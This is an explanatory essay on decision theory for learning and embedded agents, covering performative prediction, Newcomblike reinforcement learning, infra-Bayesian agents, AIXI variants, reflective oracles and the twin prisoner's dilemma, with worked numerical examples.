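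Slow cooling doesn't always work. The paper constructs a problem with three acts in which an even mix is the only ratifiable policy, but an agent close to that policy learns to move away from it. It proves that a softmax learner almost surely never settles in this problem. Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors seems to behave the same way, though this is a conjecture supported by a few simulated runs. A learner that has mostly played rock does best by switching to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The ε-greedy runs kept cycling, and each cycle took longer than the last.

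Failing to settle doesn't always lead to large losses. With ε = 0.01, that learner and its opponent are both almost predictable at any moment, so they usually draw. The learner loses only about 0.09 per round on average, compared with 3 if it settled on the ratifiable mix.

The difficulty in these problems is deliberately exaggerated. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of what happens to a car depends on what it does rather than on its reputation.

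An environment can also respond to what the agent would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) presents 25 environments that run copies of the agent to find out what it would do. In one, the agent sees a button a quarter of the time, and gets a reward of 1 for pressing it and −1 for not pressing it. When there is no button, the environment checks whether the agent would have pressed one, and gives a reward of −1 if it would have and 1 if it wouldn't. Always pressing averages −0.5 per turn, and never pressing averages 0.5. Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps, because nothing they observed connected the penalties to their tendency to press the button.

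Alexander and colleagues also tried a modification that makes an agent check whether it would have taken its recorded past acts. If it wouldn't have, it repeats one fixed act from then on. This changes nothing in ordinary environments, but it makes the agent's behaviour simpler in the imaginary histories used in these environments. The modification raised the average score of each of the four programs, and the weakest improved most, from 0.07 to 0.33. A crude rule that avoids any previously punished act still scored higher than all of them, which the researchers attribute to the simplicity of their test environments.

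### Models that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem in prediction. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative* and writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution under do(θ), an intervention on the whole model instead of on a single prediction.

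We can read their simplest example as a bank with two kinds of customer. The bank predicts default with probability 0.5 + θ for the riskier kind and 0.5 − θ for the safer kind. These predictions affect the interest rates, so the true default rates are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The bank wants to minimize the average squared error of its predictions.

Suppose it starts at θ = 0 and retrains each year on the resulting data. It moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. At 0.25, it predicts a default probability of 0.75 for the riskier customers and 75 per cent of them default, so retraining changes nothing. Such a model is called *performatively stable*.

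A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error on the data that results from its own use. In this example, that model has θ = 1/3 and an error of 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Its probabilities are less accurate than the stable model's, because it predicts that 83 per cent of the riskier customers will default when only 77 per cent do. Its error is still lower because its predictions push more of these customers into default, which makes the group's outcomes easier to predict, so a bank that cared about its customers would want a different measure of success.

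Retraining can also go on forever without the predictions settling. Suppose drivers take a road whenever an app predicts a traffic jam with probability below ½, and the road then jams. Otherwise they stay away and the road is clear. An app that retrains each day on that day's outcome will alternate between predicting 0 and 1.

To rule this out, Perdomo and colleagues limit how strongly the data respond. Let ε be the most that the distribution can shift per unit change in θ. Let γ measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if

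ε < γ/β

In the bank example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each year. Under similar conditions, every stable model is also within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data.

Later work relaxes the condition. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from earlier versions of the model as well as the latest leads to a stable model in a broader class of problems. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that algorithms whose average disadvantage compared with the best fixed model shrinks to zero converge to stability however the data respond. The traffic example has no single stable model, so that result must allow for something looser, such as a mixture of models.

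Developers of language models face this feedback when they train on text that earlier models wrote. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), repeated training of this kind can make models degenerate, but adding fresh or accumulated human data can stabilise the training.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to agents. A stable policy is one that is optimal in the environment it produces, which makes it a strongly ratifiable policy under another name, apart from states it never reaches. (They say that the framework of Bell and colleagues has no notion of equilibrium because its responses are random. But ratifiability concerns expected values, so randomness is no obstacle.)

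Their guarantee for retraining requires a very large penalty on policies that concentrate on a few states and acts. For two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the penalty's weight must exceed about 40,000, while rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most 10 after discounting. With such a penalty, the agent would hardly respond to rewards. In their simulations of a grid world where other agents could override the learner's moves, however, a weight of 1 was enough unless the others responded very sharply to small changes in the learner's policy.

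### Optimising the policy directly

Retraining reaches at best a stable policy, which may be worse than the optimal one. An agent can avoid this by comparing whole policies. In the Newcomb example with p = 0.2, it could use p = 0.25 for a while and then p = 0.15, letting the predictor adjust each time. It would earn an average of 6.25 with the first and 5.75 with the second, which shows that it should raise p. This comparison captures both the direct effect of changing p and the predictor's response, which Q-learning misses.

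Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an algorithm for policies with many probabilities:

1. Change the current policy slightly in a random direction, and also in the opposite direction.
2. Deploy both versions and estimate what each earns once the environment has responded.
3. Repeat this for many directions and combine the differences into an estimate of the slope.
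4. Move the policy a small step towards the acts that the slope favours.

This was the first method proven to get close to the optimal policy in a polynomial number of evaluations. The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly to changes in the policy and that the policy visit every state often enough. It also requires a bonus for randomising that is large compared with the environment's response, so the policy is optimal for an objective that includes that bonus.

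The practical difficulty is the number of deployments, which grows roughly with the fourth power of the accuracy, so halving the error takes about sixteen times as many. For a carmaker, each deployment means putting a slightly different driving style on the road and waiting until other drivers have noticed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies this kind of delay, but for methods that look for a stable policy. Bell and colleagues mention a possible shortcut in which an agent learns a function that predicts a policy's value from the policy itself. The agent could then compare policies it hasn't deployed, as long as they resemble ones it has.

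### Beliefs about being in a simulation

Another proposal keeps CDT and changes what the agent believes about its own situation. If the predictor works by running a copy of the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and the usual prizes. If the agent is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the original, taking one box costs $1,000. With equal probabilities, one box is better by

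0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

A probability of just over 1 in 1,001 of being the copy would be enough.

For less accurate predictors, it matters how the agent divides its belief between being the original and being the copy. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, and on tails it runs a copy of the agent and fills the box or leaves it empty according to the copy's choice. Its prediction is then right 75 per cent of the time. On one view, called *halfing*, the agent has learned nothing about the coin, so tails still has probability 1/2 and the agent has probability 1/4 of being the copy. On the rival view, *thirding*, the agent weights each position by the expected number of agents in it. Its probability of being the copy is then 1/3, because tails produces two agents and heads produces one.

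With $1,000 in the transparent box, both views favour one box. But suppose it holds $400,000. Someone choosing a policy in advance would value one box at $750,000 and both at $650,000. Thirding agrees with this ranking and halfing doesn't:

- Thirding: 1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 400,000 = $66,667 in favour of one box
- Halfing: 1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 400,000 = $50,000 in favour of both

Thirding also solves the button problem. An agent that sees a button is three times as likely to be a copy in a check as to be facing a real button. Pressing gains 2 if the button is real and loses 2 for the original agent if the one pressing is a copy. Pressing therefore has an expected value of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1, so the agent doesn't press.

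Cooper and colleagues generalise thirding to any environment that responds smoothly to the policy, even if nobody runs a copy of the agent. They prove that a CDT agent with these beliefs accepts a policy exactly when its expected value, judged in advance, does not slope upward towards any act. The best policy always passes this test, but a policy at the bottom of a dip can pass too, because the slope there is also zero. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the agent plays against a twin whose choices depend on the agent's policy. The agent accepts cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy and is worth 2.19. It also accepts always defecting, worth 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy and is worth 1.68, so it still needs some way to choose among the policies it accepts.

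The approach provably fails in some problems where the environment's response can jump, because no reasonable assignment of such beliefs makes CDT accept the best policy.

The proposal is most convincing when a predictor actually runs the agent's program. It is less convincing for the car, which would have to assign some probability to being a thought in another driver's head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that reliably chooses as it does. But comparing policies directly gives the same answer, and is simpler for a designer than giving the agent strange beliefs.

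### Planning for the worst model

So far the agent has known how the environment responds, or has been able to find out by trying. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory of *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 for agents whose models may all be wrong, for example because the world contains people and programs as complex as the agent. Such an agent keeps a set of models without giving each a probability, and chooses the policy with the best worst case across the set.

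Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind. Each element of its belief combines a probability distribution μ over histories with a weight λ and an offset b. If f gives the total reward of each history, the element values a policy at

λ × E[f] + b

where E is the expected value under μ. The agent takes the lowest of these values over the whole set. It can still average over possibilities when it has probabilities for them. When it doesn't, it keeps them as separate elements.

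The offset is there to keep plans time-consistent. Suppose a light will turn green or red with equal probability. If it turns green, the agent chooses between X and Y. It has two models:

| | Red light | Green, then X | Green, then Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Model 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Before the light changes, planning X is worth 2 under the first model and 7 under the second. Planning Y is worth 3 and 5. The worst cases are 2 for X and 3 for Y, so the agent plans Y. If the light turns green and the agent simply discards the red branch, the worst cases become 4 for X and 0 for Y, and the agent would switch to X.

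The infra-Bayesian update avoids this. When an observation rules out a branch, the agent adds that branch's share of the expected reward to the offset. Here the offset is 0.5 × 0 = 0 for the first model and 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the second. The green branch keeps its weight of 0.5, so the values are the same as before and the agent still chooses Y. The update also rescales all the elements in the same way, which doesn't affect the ranking. With only one element, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

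At each step, the program goes through a list of candidate policies, including some that randomise, finds the worst-case value of each, and draws an act from the best. The set of models can depend on the policy, so the program can handle Newcomb's problem. Aryal and colleagues tested it with $1 in the transparent box, $10 in the opaque one and predictors of varying accuracy. It took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, which is optimal. But they had given it the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had only one model and the worst-case rule made no difference. It succeeded because it compared policies, and an ordinary Bayesian agent that did so would have done equally well.

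A second test had two levers whose chances of paying could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always pulled the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would do so even if the first lever kept paying more, since an adversary might be trying to lure it into switching before lowering the first lever's chances. The Bayesian agents in the comparison did worse in their worst cases, but each was certain of one extreme combination of chances. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second lever.

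The third test is the most informative. One lever pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats "safe" and "risky" as separate elements. *Regret* is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows everything:

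| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong beliefs, but no better than one with correct beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to high regret. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls, so a regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse lever almost every time.

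They also fit a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. At that rate, a Bayesian agent that knows which lever gives more reward will avoid it if the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent, because at 4 per cent the expected loss of 0.04 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.4 equals the lever's advantage. The Bayesian agent therefore failed only because its prior was below 4 per cent. Worst-case planning is useful when nobody can estimate even roughly how likely the danger is.

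The program handles only problems with a single state, a few possible outcomes and a small set of models, and its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Aryal and colleagues are working on problems with several steps. The program's recommendations also depend on which models the designer includes. If the designer added a risky world in which the worse lever was the trapped one, both levers would have terrible worst cases, and the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer the safer one.

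## Agents that model themselves as part of the world

An *embedded agent* is part of the world it models. For example, a program runs on a machine that can break down, in a world that may contain other programs that reason as it does. Theories of embedded agents usually start from AIXI, a non-embedded agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000.

AIXI knows nothing about its environment at first. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives simpler ones more weight. If the shortest program for an environment ν is K(ν) bits long, the weight is 2^(−K(ν)), so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. At each step the agent performs an act a and receives a *percept* e, which consists of an observation and a reward. After a history h, its probability for the next percept is

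ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

where the sum runs over all the environments and w(ν | h) is the current weight of ν. When the percept arrives, AIXI multiplies each weight by ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a), which is Bayes' rule. It always chooses the act with the highest expected total reward, taking into account everything it might see and do later.

AIXI assigns no probability to its own actions. It updates the weights on its hypotheses about the environment only when it observes what happens, so it treats each action as an intervention. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen without supposing that the game is simulating the player.

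An agent that plans its later actions but never predicts them can't foresee that the world might change those actions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI only plans its later actions, so it would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly.

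Some facts about an agent's hardware don't cause this trouble. Nate Soares earlier proposed a box of prizes that destroys itself if a thermometer shows that the agent is computing too hard. Wyeth answers that a program approximating AIXI could learn from experience which computations produce heat, as long as it controls which ones it runs. The program would have a problem only if the heat made it do things it hadn't chosen.

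AIXI also can't model a world that contains a second AIXI. Its hypotheses include only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, using estimates that never decrease, and no program can do this for AIXI's own behaviour.

### Predicting acts and percepts together

The obvious remedy is to predict the acts as well. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. Each hypothesis is now a program that produces the whole history, including what the agent does. Performing an act therefore changes the weights before any percept arrives:

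w(ν | h, a) = w(ν | h) × ν(a | h) / ξ(a | h)

In Joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the agent's action a higher probability than the hypotheses did on average. This makes Joint AIXI an action-evidential agent in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. It would treat petting the kitten as evidence of infection, whereas AIXI would not.

A Bayesian learner normally learns to predict well because one of its hypotheses is true. Joint AIXI isn't guaranteed to have such a hypothesis, because its own actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions, and ask whether joint AIXI can still learn to predict its percepts.

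One test of joint AIXI uses an environment that echoes each act, so the agent sees 0 after outputting 0 and 1 after outputting 1. For some sequences of acts, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct echoes falls to zero, while AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below the weight it initially gave the echo environment. No program could compute these sequences, but the result is still surprising because a person would see the pattern almost at once.

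The failure occurs because some programs stop, or run forever without producing another symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Suppose the correct echo has probability 0.6, the wrong one has 0.01, and the other 0.39 is missing. Dividing by the total raises the probability of the correct echo to 0.6 / 0.61 ≈ 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this correction, called *normalisation*, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It therefore learns the echo even on the sequences where the original version fails, so the original must fail there because of the missing probability and not because it expects the wrong percept.

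Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the normalised version can also learn environments that involve chance, but this is still an open problem. It is therefore not guaranteed to learn that a handover of coffee succeeds with probability 0.8. It is also unknown how joint AIXI behaves when it picks its own actions. It may never produce any of the bad sequences, but nobody has proved that it learns to act well.

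### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Joint AIXI violates the *grain of truth* condition, which requires an agent to give the true world positive probability from the start. This condition is hard to meet when two agents learn about each other. Adding the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses changes the second agent's beliefs and may change its best policy. The new policy may be missing from the first agent's hypotheses, and adding it may change the first agent's policy too.

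*Reflective oracles* avoid this circularity. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?"

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a program designed to make the oracle contradict itself. The program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so either answer is false. The oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query.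 Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. If the threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer yes with probability 0.7. The man in Damascus reached a similar balance when he could not settle on either city.

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. They also built a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle, including programs that describe worlds containing agents like itself. A year later, Jan Leike and colleagues showed that a program can approximate some of these oracles with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers.

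Programs that might never produce an output are a problem for reflective oracles too, because the oracle can assign the missing probability to 0 or 1 arbitrarily. Meulemans and colleagues construct a different oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*, which leaves this probability out. But all agents that use it must share the same prior and can look only a finite number of steps ahead.

### An agent that isn't sure it will swim

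*Self-AIXI*, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has beliefs about its own policy (a self-model) as well as about its environment. It updates its self-model from its acts and its beliefs about the environment from its percepts, so it never treats its own act as evidence about the world. It values each act by assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts, and performs the act with the highest value. The self-model can then learn to predict these improved choices, so that planning one step ahead gradually becomes as effective as planning many.

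This doesn't always work. Wyeth describes an agent that wants to cross from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Say that reaching the other island is worth 10, staying is worth 8 and drowning is worth −100. If the agent gives probability q to sinking, then jumping in is worth

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q

so it jumps only if q is below about 0.018. An agent that starts with q at 0.05 values jumping at 4.5. It stays where it is, and so never finds out that it would have swum.

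Catt and colleagues assumed a condition that rules out such cases, and conjectured that it holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues disprove the conjecture. In some environments, and with some ways of measuring simplicity, an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never learns the best policy, even if its hypotheses include the truth.

AIXI would jump in at once because it assumes that it will carry out its plans. The robot goes back into the radiation because of the same assumption. Wyeth proposes an agent that predicts its actions and percepts together, uses a reflective oracle and plans one step ahead. It can learn from experience that it misbehaves in certain rooms, but it may also hesitate to swim. Wyeth tried to prove that such an agent does nearly as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, but later found an error in the proof. Self-trust helps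 an agent whose choices are reliable but is dangerous otherwise, so it should depend on evidence, as should the probability that Professor Procrastinate will write her review.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

Meulemans and colleagues build a general theory around joint prediction. Their agents assign weights to *universes*, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. At each step, an agent updates the weights first for its act, as joint AIXI does, and then for the percept. If the true universe starts with a positive weight, the agent's predictions of its acts and percepts almost surely converge to the truth.

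The true universe includes the agent's own policy, which depends on its prior. A designer who changes the prior may therefore also change what the agent has to learn. With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses are rich enough to contain universes in which several such agents interact. (Infra-Bayesian agents, like the one that Aryal and colleagues built, plan for the worst case instead.)

An agent's beliefs are *coupled* if its own policy carries information about the rest of the universe. Without coupling, an embedded agent that plans optimally behaves just like one that models only its environment. Meulemans and colleagues give two common reasons for coupling. Agents may share an origin, such as two AI systems built on the same base model, or they may have arrived separately at the same way of solving a problem. In both cases, an agent can use what it knows about itself to predict the others,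 even in situations new to all of them.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two copies of a program each have to decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. These are the payoffs to one of them:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting is better in each column, so CDT recommends it. For EDT, let m be the probability that the twin makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth 3m, and defecting is worth m + 5 × (1 − m) = 5 − 4m. Cooperating is therefore better if

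3m > 5 − 4m, which means m > 5/7 ≈ 0.71

Cooperating can be better even if the agent isn't sure that the other player is a copy. If the other player is a copy with probability α and otherwise a stranger who cooperates half the time, the probability m that both players make the same move is α + (1 − α)/2. Cooperating is then better when α exceeds 3/7.

Meulemans and colleagues show how two embedded agents could discover that they are copies. In their example, the agents play many rounds with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 but care only about the current one. With these payoffs, cooperating is better if the probability that the other player is a copy is above 1/2. Both agents start with the same prior probability α that the other is a copy. Because they are in fact identical, they always make the same choice.

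Suppose that they have both defected in every round so far, and let M be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have done so too. The probability that the other player is a copy is then α / (α + (1 − α) × M). As the rounds go by, M falls, but not to zero, because some policies always defect. If it falls towards 0.1, we get:

| Initial α | M = 1 | M = 0.5 | M = 0.2 | M = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
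| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The agents in the first row start cooperating when M falls below 0.25 and continue to cooperate from then on. Those in the second row are also copies, but they defect forever.

A moderate difference in the prior can thus have permanent effects, which qualifies a point Wyeth makes about agents with reflective oracles. For these agents, joint beliefs and separate beliefs like Self-AIXI's give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so Wyeth concludes that the choice between them makes surprisingly little difference. Enough data usually outweighs a constant factor, but the agents in the second row never produce the data that would make them cooperate.

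According to Meulemans and colleagues, a preference for simple hypotheses favours a high α, because describing two copies of an agent takes about half as many bits as describing two different agents of the same complexity. They also prove that a prior based on simplicity always couples agents with their environments to some extent. Neither result makes copies probable, however. If the agent's program takes 100 bits and the instruction to use it twice takes another 5, the universe with a copy has weight 2^(−105), while a universe with one particular 100-bit stranger has weight 2^(−200). But there may be up to 2^100 such strangers, whose total weight could reach 2^(−100), 32 times the weight of the copy. On these figures, α could be as low as 3 per cent before the agents have any evidence about each other.

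### Embedded equilibria

Game theory usually looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent could do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the only one is for both to defect. Meulemans and colleagues define equilibria in which an agent can expect that the others would also have chosen differently. Here are two models that such an agent might have:

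| | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only this agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |

Under model A, an agent that defects can be sure that its twin defects too, so defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 3. Under model B, defecting is worth 5. As the 0.01 shrinks towards zero, both models come to predict that both players always cooperate, so agents that always cooperate will never find out which model is right.

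In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent chooses the best policy given its own beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Cooperation is such an equilibrium if both agents hold model A. An *embedded equilibrium* also requires the agents to share one account of how their policies are related, which they use to judge acts they never perform. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games, embedded agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium if their hypotheses contain the truth, and an embedded equilibrium if they also all use the same mixture of hypotheses.

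When the agents must also learn their rewards, subjective equilibrium rules out almost nothing, because in any environment, any deterministic policies form an equilibrium under some set of beliefs. A robot convinced that putting a cup on the desk would cause a disaster will always hand the cup over, so it will never see anything that proves it wrong. Joint prediction can make this worse, since the robot may also treat a change in its own behaviour as evidence that it lives in a bad world. Deliberate exploration would correct such beliefs but can also do serious harm.

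### When one's own act is evidence

The model that learned from an expert which box held the prize also treated its own act as evidence, and it assigned probability 1 to finding the prize when it would find it only half the time. The same kind of reasoning correctly predicts the twin's choice in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because the probability of the act comes from a different source there.

The model used the expert's probabilities for its own act. Since it doesn't know where the prize is, it really opens box 1 with probability 0.5 wherever the prize is, and with that figure Bayes' rule gives

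P(prize in box 1 | model opens box 1) = 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

which is the same as the result of intervening.

An agent's act is therefore good evidence about a hidden state only if two conditions hold. First, acts produced in the same way must vary with the state. Second, they must still vary with it among cases that match everything the agent already knows. Tossing a coin to choose the act makes the first condition fail, and the tickle defence relies on the second failing. If either fails, conditioning with the right probabilities gives the same answer as intervening, so the agent can safely treat its acts as interventions.

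Two copies of a deterministic program with the same inputs meet both conditions, as long as neither has worked out what it will do. The result is less clear if the copies randomise, as language models usually do. Suppose that the program cooperates with probability 0.9 or 0.1, that the agent considers these equally likely, and that each copy draws its own random numbers. If the agent cooperates, there is a 0.9 probability that the program is the more cooperative one, so its twin cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is above 5/7, so cooperating is worth more (2.46) than defecting (1.72).

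Now suppose the agent reads its own code and learns that the figure is 0.9. Its twin will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so defecting is worth 4.6 and cooperating 2.7. The agent's choice was evidence about its twin's only because the agent was unsure which program it was running. The same is true of the embedded agents Meulemans and colleagues describe for repeated games. Within any one universe, the players choose independently in each round, and their acts are connected only through uncertainty about the universe.

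Comparing whole policies avoids this dependence. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each can expect

3 × p² + 5 × p(1 − p) + 1 × (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

which is highest at p = 1, whether or not the agent knows its present value of p.

An agent that becomes almost certain which action it will take also has trouble evaluating the others, as in the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues use the usual remedy of giving every history a positive probability. One of the open questions Wyeth lists is what happens when an agent reads its own source code.

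An embedded agent that learns from its own history can correct the mistake about the boxes. Once it finds a frog, it can rule out every universe in which it always finds the prize. Meulemans and colleagues favour EDT partly because it fits present AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. However, a language model trained mainly on human text has learned these probabilities from other people's actions, which is a reason to be careful with conditioning until the model has also learned from its own actions.

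### What a defender of CDT can say

Meulemans and colleagues also argue that EDT is the natural theory for embedded agents. In their view, an intervention comes from outside the system, while an embedded agent's decision is part of how the universe unfolds. Treating the decision as an intervention would throw away evidence and make the agent's predictions worse.

A defender of CDT can answer that do(a) is used to ask what depends on the act, not to claim where acts come from, and that an agent inside the world can ask this just as an agent outside it can. The twin's choice does not depend on the agent's, so the agent gains by defecting whatever the twin does.

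Once a follower of CDT has decided to defect, it can also correctly infer that its twin will defect. It uses the similarity as information about the twin, but doesn't count the twin's choice as a result of its own. Each copy gets 1, when both could have had 3. As in Newcomb's problem, a defender of CDT will say that neither copy could have gained by acting differently, since cooperating alone yields 0.

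Embeddedness does not settle this dispute, though it makes cases like the twin prisoner's dilemma more common. The theories do agree that a developer who writes the program for both copies should make it cooperate, because the developer's decision causes what both copies do.

CDT agents can also cooperate because of a false belief. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that model only their environments and give some weight to the echo, an environment that copies whatever they do. If two identical agents start with enough weight on the echo, their matching choices will convince each that its own act causes the other's, and both will cooperate. Their predictions are correct in every round they play, but an agent that acted on this belief with a stranger could lose badly.

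### What unlimited computation leaves out

None of these agents could run on a real computer. Their predictions of one another are consistent largely because they all consult the same oracle, whose answers already account for how each agent will react to the others. Real agents would have to work this out for themselves. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations, such as neural networks, to lack a grain of truth, and it is unknown how much of the theory's benefit would remain.

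Wyeth doubts that the theory of AIXI can directly address the limits on real reasoning. An agent with unlimited computing power never needs a calculator or a scratchpad, or has to decide which calculation to skip. But every agent inside a computationally limited world is also limited, so a theory of unlimited agents is in some danger of being a "theory of nothing". One could study what happens as computing power grows, but the answer may depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than its environment's. An agent much faster than its surroundings might predict everything around it, while one that shares the world with equally fast copies of itself could not simulate them all in time to act.
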